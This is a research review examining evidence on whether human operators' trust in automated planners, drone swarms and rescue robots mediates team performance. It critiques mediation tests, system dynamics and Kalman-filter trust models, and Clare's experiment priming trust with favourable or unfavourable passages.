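The results for the separate bases of trust are harder to interpret. In the high-risk group only, ratings of purpose mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, and ratings of process mediated an effect of false alarms on reliance. The second result is odd because false alarms had no overall effect on reliance, but it is possible because an indirect effect does not require a clear total effect (Hayes, Preacher and Myers, 2011).

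Chance is another possible explanation. Three ratings, two behaviours and two risk groups make twelve indirect effects of false alarms to test. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one came out significant at the 5% level. Splitting 88 people by risk and by type of error also leaves about 22 in each combination. *Small sample mediation testing* (Koopman, Howe and colleagues, 2015) warns against placing too much confidence in bootstrapped intervals from samples of 20 to 80.

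Yamani (2025), a co-author of the 2017 paper, presented a more recent experiment by Jackson and colleagues, then under review, that compared a fully reliable aid with aids that were right 70% of the time. Trust again mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. False alarms and misses lowered trust in similar ways, but the lower trust caused by misses did not change what people did while the aid was silent.

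If this is right, a supervisor's trust should matter most when something requires her to make a decision, such as a request from the planner to approve a route. It should matter less for the robots she leaves alone because nothing has drawn her attention to them. Nobody has tested this with robots.

### A drone swarm and a slow robot

The test closest to supervising robots is in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), in which 32 people supervised a swarm of drones that searched for targets. The swarm recommended whether to collect each potential target, and the operator could accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers varied how often the recommendations were right. They used "reliance" in the broad sense, to mean accepting the recommendations.

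A within-subject analysis found that trust significantly mediated the effect of a swarm's reliability on how often operators accepted its advice. Reliability had no significant effect on response time. The researchers concluded that trust helps to predict how much people will depend on the swarm, and so is more than a by-product of working with it.

A more reliable swarm made operators accept more of the correct recommendations, but it also made them reject fewer of the wrong ones. In an invented example, a swarm makes 100 recommendations. If 60 are correct, and the operator accepts 75% of those and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, she makes 45 + 24 = 69 correct decisions. If 90 are correct, and she accepts 90% of those and rejects 40% of the wrong ones, she makes 81 + 4 = 85 correct decisions.

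If she had kept her earlier habits with the better swarm, she would have made 73.5 correct decisions, so accepting its advice more readily added 11.5. Accepting the worse swarm's advice more readily to the same degree would have added only one, for a total of 70. A mediation test with acceptance as its outcome cannot distinguish these cases, because it counts every extra acceptance alike, whether the advice was good or bad.

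The source of an operator's trust may also matter. In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, the same three researchers, again with 32 participants, varied the swarm's reliability and its transparency, meaning how much the operator could see of the basis for its advice. Trust that came from reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections, and trust that came from transparency was associated with more. The usual regression has a single path b from trust to behaviour, so it would average these two opposite effects.

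The mediation study's within-subject design rules out stable habits as an explanation, but not an operator's estimate of how often the swarm was right. That estimate changes with the swarm and could raise both her trust rating and her acceptance. In the Berlin data, including it cut the link between trust and behaviour by about half, from 0.35 to 0.17. Operators may also have carried their opinion of one swarm over to the next.

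*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a smaller study, examined how waiting for a physical robot that answered questions affected 17 people's trust and dependence. Longer waits were associated with lower trust (β = −0.26, p = 0.02) and lower dependence (β = −0.39, p < 0.01). A Sobel test, an older method that assumes the indirect effect is normally distributed, gave a significant mediation effect of 0.28 (p = 0.01).

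The positive sign is puzzling, because the indirect effect should be negative if waiting lowers trust and trust raises dependence. The 0.28 may be path b alone, in which case the indirect effect is −0.26 × 0.28 ≈ −0.07, a little under a fifth of the total. The reported p-values also imply about 80 data points, several from each person. Ordinary regressions treat these as independent, so the evidence for mediation is weaker than the p-value suggests.

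### How trust can mediate and still correlate weakly with dependence

Patton's review found an average correlation of only about 0.15 between people's trust ratings and their dependence on automation, so it may seem strange that trust could mediate a significant effect in an experiment with 32 people.

The two results concern different questions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each additional point of trust raises every operator's acceptance of a planner's advice by 10 percentage points. Operators' trust ratings of the same planner have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, mostly because people use the scale differently, while their actual trust has a standard deviation of only 0.5. Factors unrelated to trust, such as workload and self-confidence, add variation in acceptance rates with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The correlation between rated trust and acceptance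 across these operators is then only about 0.08.

Suppose 32 of these operators use a worse planner and then a better one. The better planner raises their trust by 1.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of one point because some notice the improvement more than others. A within-subject analysis removes differences in how operators use the trust scale and in how much advice they usually accept. If other influences on the change in acceptance have a standard deviation of 10 points, changes in trust and changes in acceptance correlate at about 0.7. The indirect effect is 12 percentage points and clearly significant, even though trust is almost useless for predicting which operators will accept more advice than others.

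Trust can also correlate with responses without being a mediator. The correlation was 0.35 in the Berlin experiment, more than twice the average in Patton's review, but Wiczorek and Manzey found no mediation. They had pooled five groups with very different alarm systems, and people with better alarms both trusted them somewhat more and responded to them more often.

A within-person indirect effect can be clearly significant and still account for only a small part of the change in what operators do.

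### No test reaches system performance

The outcome in all of these tests is dependence, meaning how often people complied with an alarm, relied on its silence or accepted advice. There seems to be no published mediation test, from 2026 or earlier, that extends through trust and dependence to the performance of a person and robots together.

Part of the reason may be how researchers have defined trust. The U.S. National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that many studies of system performance define or measure trust as reliance or compliance. Such studies cannot separate trust from dependence on the automation.

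Ranes and colleagues measured trust, automation use and scores in their experiment with Army aviators, but they did not estimate the indirect effect of trust on scores through use. The estimate would presumably have been close to zero, since trust did not predict use, and very uncertain because there were only 17 participants. The system also prompted aviators to switch on the automation when their performance fell below a threshold, so some of the use came when they were already doing badly. That could make the automation look less helpful than it was.

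In their introduction, they write that few studies have quantified how trust and its "mediators" affect task performance. They list task difficulty, workload and a person's general propensity to trust automation as mediators. Workload could be one if distrust makes an operator busier. Task difficulty is better described as a moderator, a variable that changes the strength of an effect, because an operator's trust cannot make a task harder.

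Other work connects trust with performance but leaves out the steps between them. In *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied teams that controlled a remotely piloted aircraft with a teammate they believed was autonomous but who was secretly a person (the "Wizard of Oz" method). Teams that performed poorly trusted this teammate less than other teams did. Low trust may have hurt their performance, but repeated failure could also have lowered their trust.

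*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (March 2026) used a computer model of people and robots that follow programmed rules. Robot reliability and human expertise strongly affected the teams' productivity, with effect sizes (η², which has a maximum of 1) of 0.93 and 0.71. The robots' social characteristics affected trust, but trust did not translate directly into performance. From this, the paper suggests that trust may mediate between social characteristics and team outcomes. It did not test this formally, but recommends a mediation analysis in future work.

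That inference is weak because a finding that trust does not translate into performance counts against mediation, unless some other variable is hiding the effect. Also, trust in a simulation can influence performance only through the rules the programmers wrote. A mediation analysis would therefore show how the model works, which might differ from how people behave.

A direct test with robots would need many more participants than these experiments had. Suppose that a better planner raises trust by 1.2 points, that each point of trust raises acceptance of the planner's advice by 10 percentage points, and that each 10-point rise in acceptance adds half a victim to the operator's score. The effect through trust is then 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 victims. If scores have a standard deviation of four victims, a simple comparison would need about 700 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting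 that difference. Mediation tests and within-subject designs can require fewer, but 32 would probably still be too few.

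## Models in which trust and performance affect each other

Mediation tests assume that performance does not affect trust. If it does, the feedback can hide trust's effect on performance. Suppose the planner would find ten victims by itself on a good day and six on a bad one. On bad days the operator loses trust, drives the robots more herself and finds another four. The team finds ten victims every day, so trust and performance do not correlate, although the team would have found only six on the bad days if she had kept her trust.

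Some researchers have written simulations that update trust, intervention and performance together from moment to moment. Several are system dynamics models, which consist of stocks (quantities that accumulate over time) and feedback loops between them. Wang and Kosowski (2019), in *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*, distinguish balancing loops, which counteract a change as a thermostat does, from reinforcing loops, which amplify it.

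### The model of the rescue robots

Gao and colleagues built their 2013 model from the search-and-rescue data. It represents a single operator instead of a pair.

Victims move from a stock of unfound victims to a stock of found ones. The rate depends on how fast the robots search by themselves plus what the operator adds, and it falls as fewer victims remain unfound. Gao and colleagues borrowed this part from models of how diseases and new products spread.

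The simulated operator judges the planner by dividing the current rate of discovery by the rate she expected. If she expected a victim every minute and the team finds one every two minutes, she perceives the planner's capability as 50%. Her trust moves towards that percentage with a delay. The lower her trust, the more often she drives robots by hand, and the more she drives, the faster the team finds victims. This is a balancing loop, because poor results lead to more driving, which improves the results.

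A second loop limits the benefit by shrinking the operator's contribution when workload exceeds 70%. The model calculates workload by converting the number of teleoperations to a scale from 0 to 100%. The 70% threshold comes from the rule of thumb about utilization, so it does not carry over exactly to a rescaled count of teleoperations.

In the trust loop, the rate of discovery includes victims that the operator found by driving, so her own good work raises her trust in the planner. The model also keeps her expectations fixed, though a real operator would probably expect to find fewer victims late in a search. Once the team has found two-thirds of the victims, the same search effort should find new ones at about a third of the original rate. Perceived capability then falls to a third of its starting value, and trust starts to fall too, even if the planner is searching as well as ever.

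### Where the fitted trust comes from

Gao and colleagues first fitted the model to the average operator. They then reproduced the groups with high, medium and low teleoperation by changing only the operator's initial trust and a time constant that governs how slowly trust changes. They assumed that operators who teleoperated least began with the most trust and were slowest to revise it, and picked values that gave a good fit.

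| Teleoperation group | Starting trust | Time constant | Trust after 25 minutes (worked example) | R² for teleoperation over time | Error in final victims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 1,800 s | 35% | 0.41 | 2.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 3,600 s | 57% | 0.81 | 1.7% |
| Low | 95% | 5,400 s | 84% | 0.20 | 0.4% |

The fourth column is a calculation that shows which setting matters more. It uses an ordinary first-order lag, the form in which Wang and Kosowski write the trust equation of a closely related model:

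change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) / time constant

If perceived capability stays constant at C, trust after t seconds is C + (T₀ − C)e^(−t/τ), where T₀ is starting trust and τ is the time constant. If C is 50% for everyone, the low group's trust after a 25-minute (1,500-second) session is 50 + 45 × e^(−1,500/5,400) ≈ 84%. The same formula gives 57% for the medium group and 35% for the high group.

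The groups finished with different levels of trust mostly because they started with different levels. If all three groups had started at 60% and kept their own time constants, they would have finished between 54% and 58%. If they had kept their own starting values and shared the medium group's time constant, they would have finished at 27%, 57% and 80%. The shortest time constant is half an hour, which is longer than the session, so no group has time to learn much about the planner.

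These percentages are not measurements. Participants never rated their trust, and Gao and colleagues chose the values to match how often people drove.

The example also fits poorly with the researchers' explanation that operators in the experiment drove more because they were losing trust. An operator whose trust starts at 15% and who sees a planner working at 50% gains trust, so she should drive less as the session goes on. Her trust could fall only if she perceived the planner's capability as below 15%.

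### How well the model fits

The 2.3% error for victims found, the most impressive figure in the paper, was measured on data that the researchers had used to tune the model. The R² values for victims found over time, from 0.985 to 0.998, are less impressive than they look because any two curves that climb steadily from zero will correlate strongly. For instance, a straight line has an R² of 0.98 against a curve whose slope gradually falls to about a third of its initial value.

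Predicting teleoperation over time is a harder test, and the results are mixed. The model matched the medium group's steady rise. It missed the high group's first minutes, when its members were still reaching their usual pace, and leaving out the first two minutes reduced the typical error by 31%. For the low group, Gao and colleagues argue that an R² of 0.20 is not a failure, because these operators' driving hardly varied and a model should not fit small fluctuations. That is reasonable, but it means the low group provides almost no evidence about how trust changes during a session.

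The model also reproduces the finding that the high group found no more victims than the medium group. In the model, overload cancels the benefit of the extra driving. Gao and colleagues added overload after seeing the experimental result, so the match does not test whether overload was the cause.

### Clare's scheduling model

In his doctoral thesis of the same year, Clare developed the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling model, or CHAS. It simulates an operator of the military simulator used in the replanning experiments, who can add search tasks or ask for a new schedule. Performance is the share of the map that the vehicles have searched:

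search rate = (automation's speed + operator's contribution) × share of the map still unsearched

Clare estimated the automation's speed by running a mission with an "obedient" operator, who accepted every schedule and never added a search task. The vehicles covered 56.2% of the map. A speed of 2.9 cells per second fits this result, since the map has 4,150 cells and the equation gives 1 − e^(−2.9 × 1,200/4,150) ≈ 57% after 20 minutes.

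He then fitted speeds to an earlier experiment in which 30 people each ran two missions. Compared with the automation alone, operators seemed to lower the speed by 0.5 cells per second in the 26 missions with the poorest coverage and raise it by 2.0 cells per second in the 11 with the best.

Clare had no trust ratings from this experiment either, so as a proxy he used operators' satisfaction with the planner's schedules, which they rated from 1 to 5 after each mission. Less satisfied operators created more search tasks (a correlation of −0.39), and operators in the best missions were less satisfied than those in the worst. But low trust may not have caused the extra search tasks, because an operator who has watched the vehicles neglect half the map has reason both to add search tasks and to give the schedules a low rating.

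CHAS models the operator more realistically than the rescue-robot model does, because she notices a change in search speed only after a delay and her expectations drift towards what she sees. The gap between expected and perceived speed determines the planner's perceived capability through an S-shaped curve, which drops quickly as the gap grows from zero to 30%. Her trust follows perceived capability with a lag, as before. Since her expectations adjust, a slowdown late in the mission reduces her trust less than it would if she still expected the early pace.

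Drifting expectations also create a reinforcing loop. An operator who sees fast progress comes to expect it, so smaller shortfalls disappoint her and she steps in more, which keeps progress fast. An operator used to slow progress may be content to leave the planner alone.

Overload creates another feedback loop between trust and performance. CHAS measures workload as the share of time the operator is busy, including time spent on tasks such as identifying targets, which don't depend on her trust in the planner. When workload exceeds 70%, her interventions become less useful, so the search slows, her trust falls and she intervenes more, which raises her workload further. Clare simulated a mission with more of the tasks unrelated to trust, which raised workload from around 50% to over 75%. Coverage fell, though not dramatically, and the simulated operator created more and more search tasks.

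The link from intervention to performance is the weakest part of CHAS. Clare set the four parameters of an S-shaped curve from three estimates: the best missions, the worst missions and the average of all missions. On this curve, an operator who creates fewer than about 2.5 search tasks every two minutes makes the search slower than it would be with the automation alone. An operator who creates none should be near the curve's minimum of −1 cell per second, which implies about 42% coverage. But the obedient operator created none, and the vehicles covered 56.2%.

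The poor performers must therefore have held the vehicles back in some other way, perhaps by taking too long over new schedules, which Clare found they did spend longer on. The difference that the curve shows as an effect of search tasks comes partly from something else about these people, and CHAS in turn models the number of search tasks as an effect of trust.

### Checks on CHAS

Clare tested his model more thoroughly than Gao and colleagues tested theirs. He checked that the units matched in every equation and that the results stayed the same when he halved or doubled the time step. He also tried extreme inputs. When the automation searched at 12 times its normal speed, coverage quickly reached 100% and went no higher, as it should.

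Clare then compared the model with data from three experiments: the one he had built it from, another on the same simulator under different conditions, and the search-and-rescue experiment. The third comparison shows that the model's structure can work for a different task, but it is still a fit because he first had to adapt the model to that task.

Wang and Kosowski later rebuilt CHAS from its published description and got similar outputs from the same inputs. This rules out a programming error as the source of the results, but it does not show whether people behave like the simulated operator.

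### Deciding when to switch

CHAS takes its treatment of trust from a model that Ji Gao and John Lee published in 2006. (A different Gao wrote the rescue-robot paper.) They simulated an operator of a pasteurization plant like the one in Lee and Moray's experiments. According to *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms* (Li, 2019), the operator's trust and self-confidence both change with experience. The difference between them accumulates into a preference for one kind of control, and she switches when the preference passes a threshold.

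In a simplified example, trust is 40%, self-confidence is 60%, and the operator takes over when the accumulated difference (trust minus self-confidence) reaches −50. Each minute adds −20, so she takes over in the third minute. If the planner recovers after one minute and her trust returns to 60%, she never takes over.

In the model, an operator can also stay in manual control for too long. She learns about the automatic controllers mainly while she uses them, so after taking over she may not notice that they have improved. Li points out some limits of the model. It includes only one automatic system, it treats automatic and manual control as strict alternatives, and the researchers set its parameters in advance instead of estimating them for each person. A strict choice between automatic and manual control poorly fits a supervisor of six robots, who may take over one and leave the other five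 under automatic control.

### Estimating trust from second to second

Li's own model instead estimates what an operator's trust rating will be at each moment, using the logs and slider ratings from the 2018 swarm experiment. It uses a Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track something they cannot observe directly, such as an aircraft's position from noisy radar readings. The filter predicts the next value, then corrects the prediction when new data arrive.

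The prediction adjusts the previous estimate of trust after a switch of control by the operator, a switch by the system, or a short steering command that corrects the swarm. The correction to this prediction uses what was on the screen some seconds earlier: whether the robots' headings had become more varied, whether the swarm had spread out, and whether it was finding more targets.

In an invented example, an operator's trust is estimated at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator makes one correcting command, which lowers the estimate by 0.05 to 0.55. The number of targets found then improves, which counts as 1. If the filter's predicted value is 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055, the error is 1 − 0.055 = 0.945. Adding 3% of that error raises the estimate by 0.03 × 0.945 ≈ 0.03, to 0.58.

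Li fitted a separate Kalman filter to each participant's first two trials under each control arrangement and tested it on the third. The typical error was 0.10 to 0.12, or about two points on the 20-point slider. A model from the group that ran the experiment had errors of 0.15 to 0.17. Xu and Dudek's model had errors of 0.23 to 0.26, but they designed it for a single robot whose failures are easy to see, and Li concedes that the swarm data lacked some of the information their model needs. *A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control* (Li, Lewis and Sycara, 2020) also reports that the filter outperformed both models.

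Testing on a separate trial is a strength. However, Li also gave each filter the participant's average rating from the first two trials, and did not report how well that average would have done by itself. People differ a good deal in where they keep the slider, so predicting each person's average throughout might have done nearly as well as the filters.

The filter provides little evidence about whether trust causes intervention. It treats a correcting command as evidence that trust has dropped, and Li restricted the effect of such commands to zero or below, so the fit could not have shown that they indicate a rise in trust. The filter also does not predict what the operator will do next or how many targets she will find.

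The swarm data also cast doubt on the link from performance back to trust, on which the system dynamics models depend. The correlation between the swarm's performance and participants' trust ratings was −0.08 when participants steered, −0.01 in the mixed arrangement and 0.14 when the algorithm steered. In the mixed arrangement, it rose to 0.27 while the algorithm was in charge, perhaps because people who are not steering have more attention for the results. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, concluded that people could not easily perceive how well the swarm was doing and judged it by its physical behaviour instead. If rescue operators are similar, a fall in the rate of discovery may not lower their trust until robots visibly misbehave.

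Li's filters had a delay of about ten seconds, while the rescue-robot model had time constants of 30 to 90 minutes. These measure different things. The delay is how long the operator takes to start reacting to the display, including the swarm's slow response and the time before she moves the slider. The time constant is how long trust takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its new level. Still, a trust rating that responds in seconds is hard to reconcile with trust that barely changes in a 25-minute session.

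### Speed as well as accuracy

Most of these models link trust to how well the automation performs, without separating how fast it works from how often it is right. *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* (2019) describes a model of trust in which the operator weighs speed against accuracy. The researchers calibrated it with data from 33 people who used an automated aid to supervise a foraging swarm. The model closely reproduced how often people relied on the aid and how many targets they collected.

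In a hypothetical ten-minute task, a slow aid checks 30 objects and classifies about 27 correctly, while a fast aid checks 60 and classifies about 42 correctly. If each mistake cancels one success, both score 24. If mistakes carry no penalty, the fast aid wins by 42 to 27, and if each mistake cancels two successes, the slow aid wins by 21 to 6. Two operators could know exactly how reliable the fast aid is and still disagree about using it, because one minds mistakes more. A researcher using a model that includes only reliability would have to attribute their disagreement to different levels of trust.

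### Trust as a rule for assigning tasks

In larger teams, a planner could use people's trust in each robot to decide which robot gets which job. Obi, Wang and colleagues compared four ways of calculating trust with a version that ignored trust in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024). Their own method resembles CHAS in that trust rises when a robot does better than expected and falls when it does worse, with a limit on how much one result can change it. In another of the four, by Guo and Yang, trust is the weighted number of successes divided by the weighted number of successes and failures.

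Obi and colleagues simulated every team member, including the humans. They ran each combination 100 times, with teams searching a map 100 metres square that had ten points of interest.

With two humans and two robots, the version without trust tied for the best success rate, at 35%. With five of each, its success rate was 60%, and the trust models' rates were between 60% and 63%. With ten of each, the best two trust models reached 82%, and Obi and colleagues say that the trust models beat the version without trust most of the time. They conclude that trust matters more in large teams.

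These small differences are weak evidence for that conclusion. In the largest team, the paper's own method was the fastest by 0.15 seconds in 49. This difference was reported as significant, but with 100 runs per method and standard deviations of nine and ten seconds, chance alone would typically produce a gap of more than a second. The terrain also changed with team size, from flat to rough to full of obstacles, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

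The results depend on which effects of trust the programmers built in, as they do in the March 2026 agent-based simulation of robot teams. Obi and colleagues tested whether a number calculated from a robot's record helps to assign tasks. A planner could use such a number whether or not anyone trusted the robot to that degree.

### What a good fit can prove

Gao and colleagues named a variable in their rescue-robot model "trust" on the basis of interviews and earlier research. The model would produce the same curves if the variable were called "reluctance to drive", so its fit cannot confirm that the variable represents trust without a separate measure of trust.

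They sorted sessions by how often the operator drove, then looked for the starting trust that would make a simulated operator drive that often. Less trust means more driving in the model, so their method also made it almost inevitable that the group that drove least would have the highest starting trust.

The queueing simulation of the same experiment reproduced its average results without a variable for trust, so other explanations also fit. Wang and Kosowski note that such models usually represent how often an operator chooses to step in as a probability distribution, which they regard as an implicit form of trust. The distribution could equally represent skill, boredom or habit.

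A good fit shows that the proposed loop can produce the data. This is useful because a bad fit at every setting would be evidence against the theory. Gao and colleagues claim no more than this. They write that their two settings need not be the only or the best ones, and that fitting one data set is not enough to validate a model.

Starting trust can explain most of the difference between operators who drove a lot and those who drove a little only if people arrive with very different levels of trust and these levels largely determine how often they intervene. Patton and Wickens's review provides evidence against this, because people's trust ratings correlated only weakly with their dependence on automation. Either the ratings are poor measures of trust, or the model attributes to trust effects that come from self-confidence, skill or the way partners shared the work.

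A model is more credible if it predicts results before they are collected. Li's test on each participant's third trial partly meets this standard, but Li predicted ratings, not behaviour. Clare went further by using CHAS to predict how coverage would change if he altered operators' trust before a mission, then running the experiment.

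## What happened when operators' trust was changed on purpose

When researchers only measure trust, something else, such as skill, may explain both an operator's trust and her results. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning operators to read either praise of the planner or complaints about it, then giving them all the same planner. If one group does clearly better, the difference is probably due to what they read.

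The reading may still have affected performance through something other than trust. Complaints could make operators try harder or give them ideas about how to use the planner. Changing trust therefore gives stronger evidence than measuring it, but only if the manipulation changes trust enough to matter and changes nothing else that affects performance.

Clare tried changing operators' trust on purpose in the last experiment of his thesis, to test predictions from his CHAS model. The experiment was later published as *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015).

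### Praise and complaints

Forty-eight people, nearly all students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each ran two 20-minute missions on the military simulator from the replanning experiments. They supervised four vehicles, under rules for when they could destroy hostile targets. After the training slides, 16 people read a favourable passage about the automated scheduler, 16 read an unfavourable one, and 16 read no passage.

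Clare built both passages from comments by people who had used the scheduler in an earlier experiment. The favourable passage said that 87% of them had found the scheduler fast enough, and quoted one saying, "The system is easy to use and intuitive to work with." The unfavourable passage said that 53% had disagreed with the scheduler's plans and wanted to assign tasks by hand. One of them had written, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

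Every two minutes during a mission, a small window prompted operators to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to be performing, and how much they trusted the scheduler. The main measure of performance was the share of the map searched. Clare also recorded targets found, time spent tracking them, hostile targets destroyed and targets destroyed by mistake.

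Clare also tried to influence operators by adding a red line to a graph of their progress and telling them it was the average of previous users. For half of them the line ended at 53.2% of the map, the average of an earlier group of poor performers, and for the other half at 76.6%, the average of the best. Clare hoped the high line would raise expectations, so that operators would be disappointed in the scheduler and intervene more. Instead, it lowered their expectations and left trust about the same (4.81 against 5.08, p = 0.395). It also reduced their confidence in their own performance by 30%, and 79% of them wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those who saw the low line. Coverage was 63% in both groups.

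In one of each person's two missions, the graph also ran two minutes late. The delay did not change trust either, but operators searched 65.1% of the map with it and 60.8% without it. Clare had used CHAS to predict a small difference in the opposite direction. He reports that the delay had no significant effect (p = 0.486) in an analysis that adjusted for a questionnaire score. The 4.3-point gap would probably have been significant in a simple comparison of each person's two missions. But trust was the same in both conditions, so we can learn little about trust from the gap.

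### Trust changed and coverage did not

To predict coverage, Clare had to guess how far each passage would move trust. He assumed that readers would adopt the attitudes of the people quoted. Those people's satisfaction with the scheduler was 12% above average in the favourable passage and 23% below average in the unfavourable one. Because the scheduler was good but not the best possible, the simulated operators with less trust stepped in more and searched more of the map.

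| Passage | Assumed change in trust | Trust before missions (1–7) | Trust during missions (1–7) | Predicted coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | −23% | 5.13 | 4.46 | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| None | 0 | 5.44 | 4.82 | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Favourable | +12% | 6.19 | 5.54 | 60.3% | 62.4% |

The favourable passage raised trust significantly, by about 14% before the missions and 15% during them. The unfavourable passage lowered it by only 6 to 7%, which was not significant. After both missions, a 12-question survey found no significant difference in trust between the three groups, and Clare concludes that the effect had worn off. The group averages were still in the expected order, so the effect may have shrunk rather than disappeared.

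Coverage was almost identical in the three groups (p = 0.984). The experiment was large enough for this to count against the prediction. Clare expected the two groups of readers to differ by 8.3 points, but they differed by 0.5. Even if each operator's two missions were as alike as possible, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −6 to 7, which excludes the predicted 8.3.

This result is weaker evidence against the model because the unfavourable passage lowered trust much less than Clare had assumed. Scaling his predictions to the trust ratings people gave before the missions would reduce the expected gap to about four points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

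The groups did differ on one measure of performance. In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or a hostile one against the rules, and 11 of those missions came from people who had read the unfavourable passage (p = 0.001). This group was also 61% slower than the favourable group to answer a chat message in the fifth minute and 46% slower in the eleventh. Clare thinks distrust probably left these operators less attention to spare, so they missed or misread their instructions. However, they were not significantly busier than the others, and they answered a later message just as quickly. The 11 missions could also have come from as few as six people. If the effect is real, lower trust made the most serious kind of error more common without improving coverage.

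The same data show that measured trust can be misleading. Clare compared the 17 missions with the best coverage with the 15 with the worst. Operators in the best missions began with lower trust that stayed about the same, while those in the worst began with higher trust and lost it over the mission. He takes this as evidence that good operators find the right level of trust early. But Clare did not assign these levels of trust, and when he did assign people to read passages that changed their trust, coverage did not change accordingly. The operators who started out more trusting may have been less skilled.

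### The frequent video-game players

The experiment's best-known result comes from the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week. Of these, the five who had read the unfavourable passage searched 66.0% of the map on average, and the six who had read the favourable one searched 59.6%. The abstract of the 2015 paper reports this 6.4-point difference as a 10% improvement. It also reports that priming, the use of the passages to shape trust in advance, had a "substantial impact on system performance", but does not mention that coverage was the same between groups when all participants were included. A summary in The Psychologist, *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015), does mention this.

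The rest of the gamers' behaviour fits the claim that trust affects performance through intervention. Those who had read the unfavourable passage reported less trust during the missions, asked for new schedules more often and created more search tasks. If the claim is right, the whole chain from trust to intervention to performance occurred in one group of people.

But while coverage was Clare's main measure from the start, he had not planned to analyse gamers separately. He decided to do so after finding that gamers spent less of the mission busy, and that by chance more of them had seen the low red line than the high one. By then he had run 65 tests of 24 measures against his three manipulations.

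The difference in coverage was also not quite significant (p = 0.086), and that figure treats the 22 missions as independent even though each gamer flew two. If each gamer's two missions had been identical, p would be about 0.26. Clare reports in a footnote that the difference was significant among gamers who saw the low red line (p = 0.046), but that comparison had only four people in each group.

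The passages work on gamers in particular only if gamers respond to them differently from everyone else. The group averages imply that non-gamers searched about 61.5% of the map after the unfavourable passage and 64.1% after the favourable one, a small difference in the opposite direction to the gamers'. Clare reports no test of whether the passages affected the two subgroups' coverage differently. Even if all the missions were independent, the contrast between the subgroups would be slightly less than two standard errors. Confirming a gap of 6.4 points would take roughly 30 gamers in each group.

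Clare also argues that the gamers' results confirm CHAS, because all his predictions lie within one standard error of what they achieved. That test is easy to pass because standard errors are large with so few people. They are about 2.7 points for the two groups of readers, and the prediction of 68.6% for the unfavourable group barely falls within that range. A forecast that the passages would have no effect, with both groups at 62.7%, would have missed the range by about half a point for each group.

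The model also produced those figures from incorrect assumptions about initial trust. Before the missions, gamers who had read the unfavourable passage trusted the scheduler about 3% more than gamers who had read nothing, although Clare had assumed they would trust it 23% less. Those who had read the favourable passage trusted it 23% more, about twice the increase he had assumed. The gamers' results therefore do not support the abstract's claim that lowering initial trust improved performance, because only the favourable passage had clearly changed their trust before the missions.

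### Whether the passages changed more than trust

The gamers' mouse clicks suggest that the passages affected behaviour partly by some means other than trust, because the passage that changed trust more changed clicking less. Gamers who had read nothing averaged 299 clicks per mission. Those who had read the favourable passage averaged 277, even though they trusted the scheduler much more. Those who had read the unfavourable passage averaged 381, although their trust was about the same as the unprimed gamers' before the missions and about 8% lower during them, a difference that was not significant. This evidence is weak because Clare only thought of counting clicks after the experiment and each group had five to seven people, but the 10% improvement comes from the same small groups.

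The wording of the passages could explain this result. The favourable one included the comment "I usually just accepted the plan created by the automated scheduler", which describes dependence. The unfavourable one mentioned tricking the scheduler and the "superior reasoning capacity of humans". Readers could have copied these habits whatever they thought of the scheduler, and gamers may be quicker to try such a tip. Clare similarly suggests that the complaints may have reminded gamers of how they manipulate the software in games.

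Operators' expectations changed along with their trust. During the missions, people who had read the favourable passage expected more of the system than those who had read the unfavourable one (5.96 against 5.27 out of 7). But the groups were equally confident about their own performance afterwards, so the passages probably did not work by making people surer of themselves.

A better test would use passages that differ only in how favourably they describe the scheduler and give no hints about what to do. A separate group could read only the hints. If the hints alone produced the extra search tasks, the gamers' improvement would not be an effect of trust.

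### Changing the robots instead of the description

Other experimenters change trust by changing the automation itself, as Hussein and colleagues did in a 2020 *Ergonomics* experiment that varied a swarm's reliability and transparency. Higher trust was associated with greater dependence and shorter response times, whether it came from reliability or transparency. Only trust that came from transparency was associated with rejecting more of the wrong advice.

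This matters for performance because two operators can accept a swarm's recommendations equally often and get different results. In an invented example, a swarm makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and two operators each accept 84. The first can't tell good recommendations from bad, so on average she accepts about 67 good ones and rejects about 3 bad ones, for about 70 correct decisions. The second can see why the swarm recommends each target. She accepts 76 good ones and rejects 12 bad ones, for 88 correct decisions.

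The second operator makes 18 more correct decisions because of what she can see, and she might make them whatever her level of trust. Hussein and colleagues recommend transparency when people need to take part in the swarm's decisions, especially if the swarm is very reliable. That is sound advice for designers, but making a swarm more transparent changes the operator's knowledge and her trust at the same time, so an experiment that does this cannot show how much of the improvement came from trust.

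Varying reliability has the same problem, because it changes the team's score directly as well as changing trust. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), participants worked with a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. To change their trust, the researchers made the system right 67% of the time in one condition and 84% in the other, without telling participants the figures. Participants could choose whether to review each classification before moving on. Someone who never reviewed any would score 17 percentage points higher with the better system, even if they trusted both equally. Varying reliability suits the study's purpose, which is to estimate trust from physiological signals, but it is a poor way to find out how trust affects the team's score.

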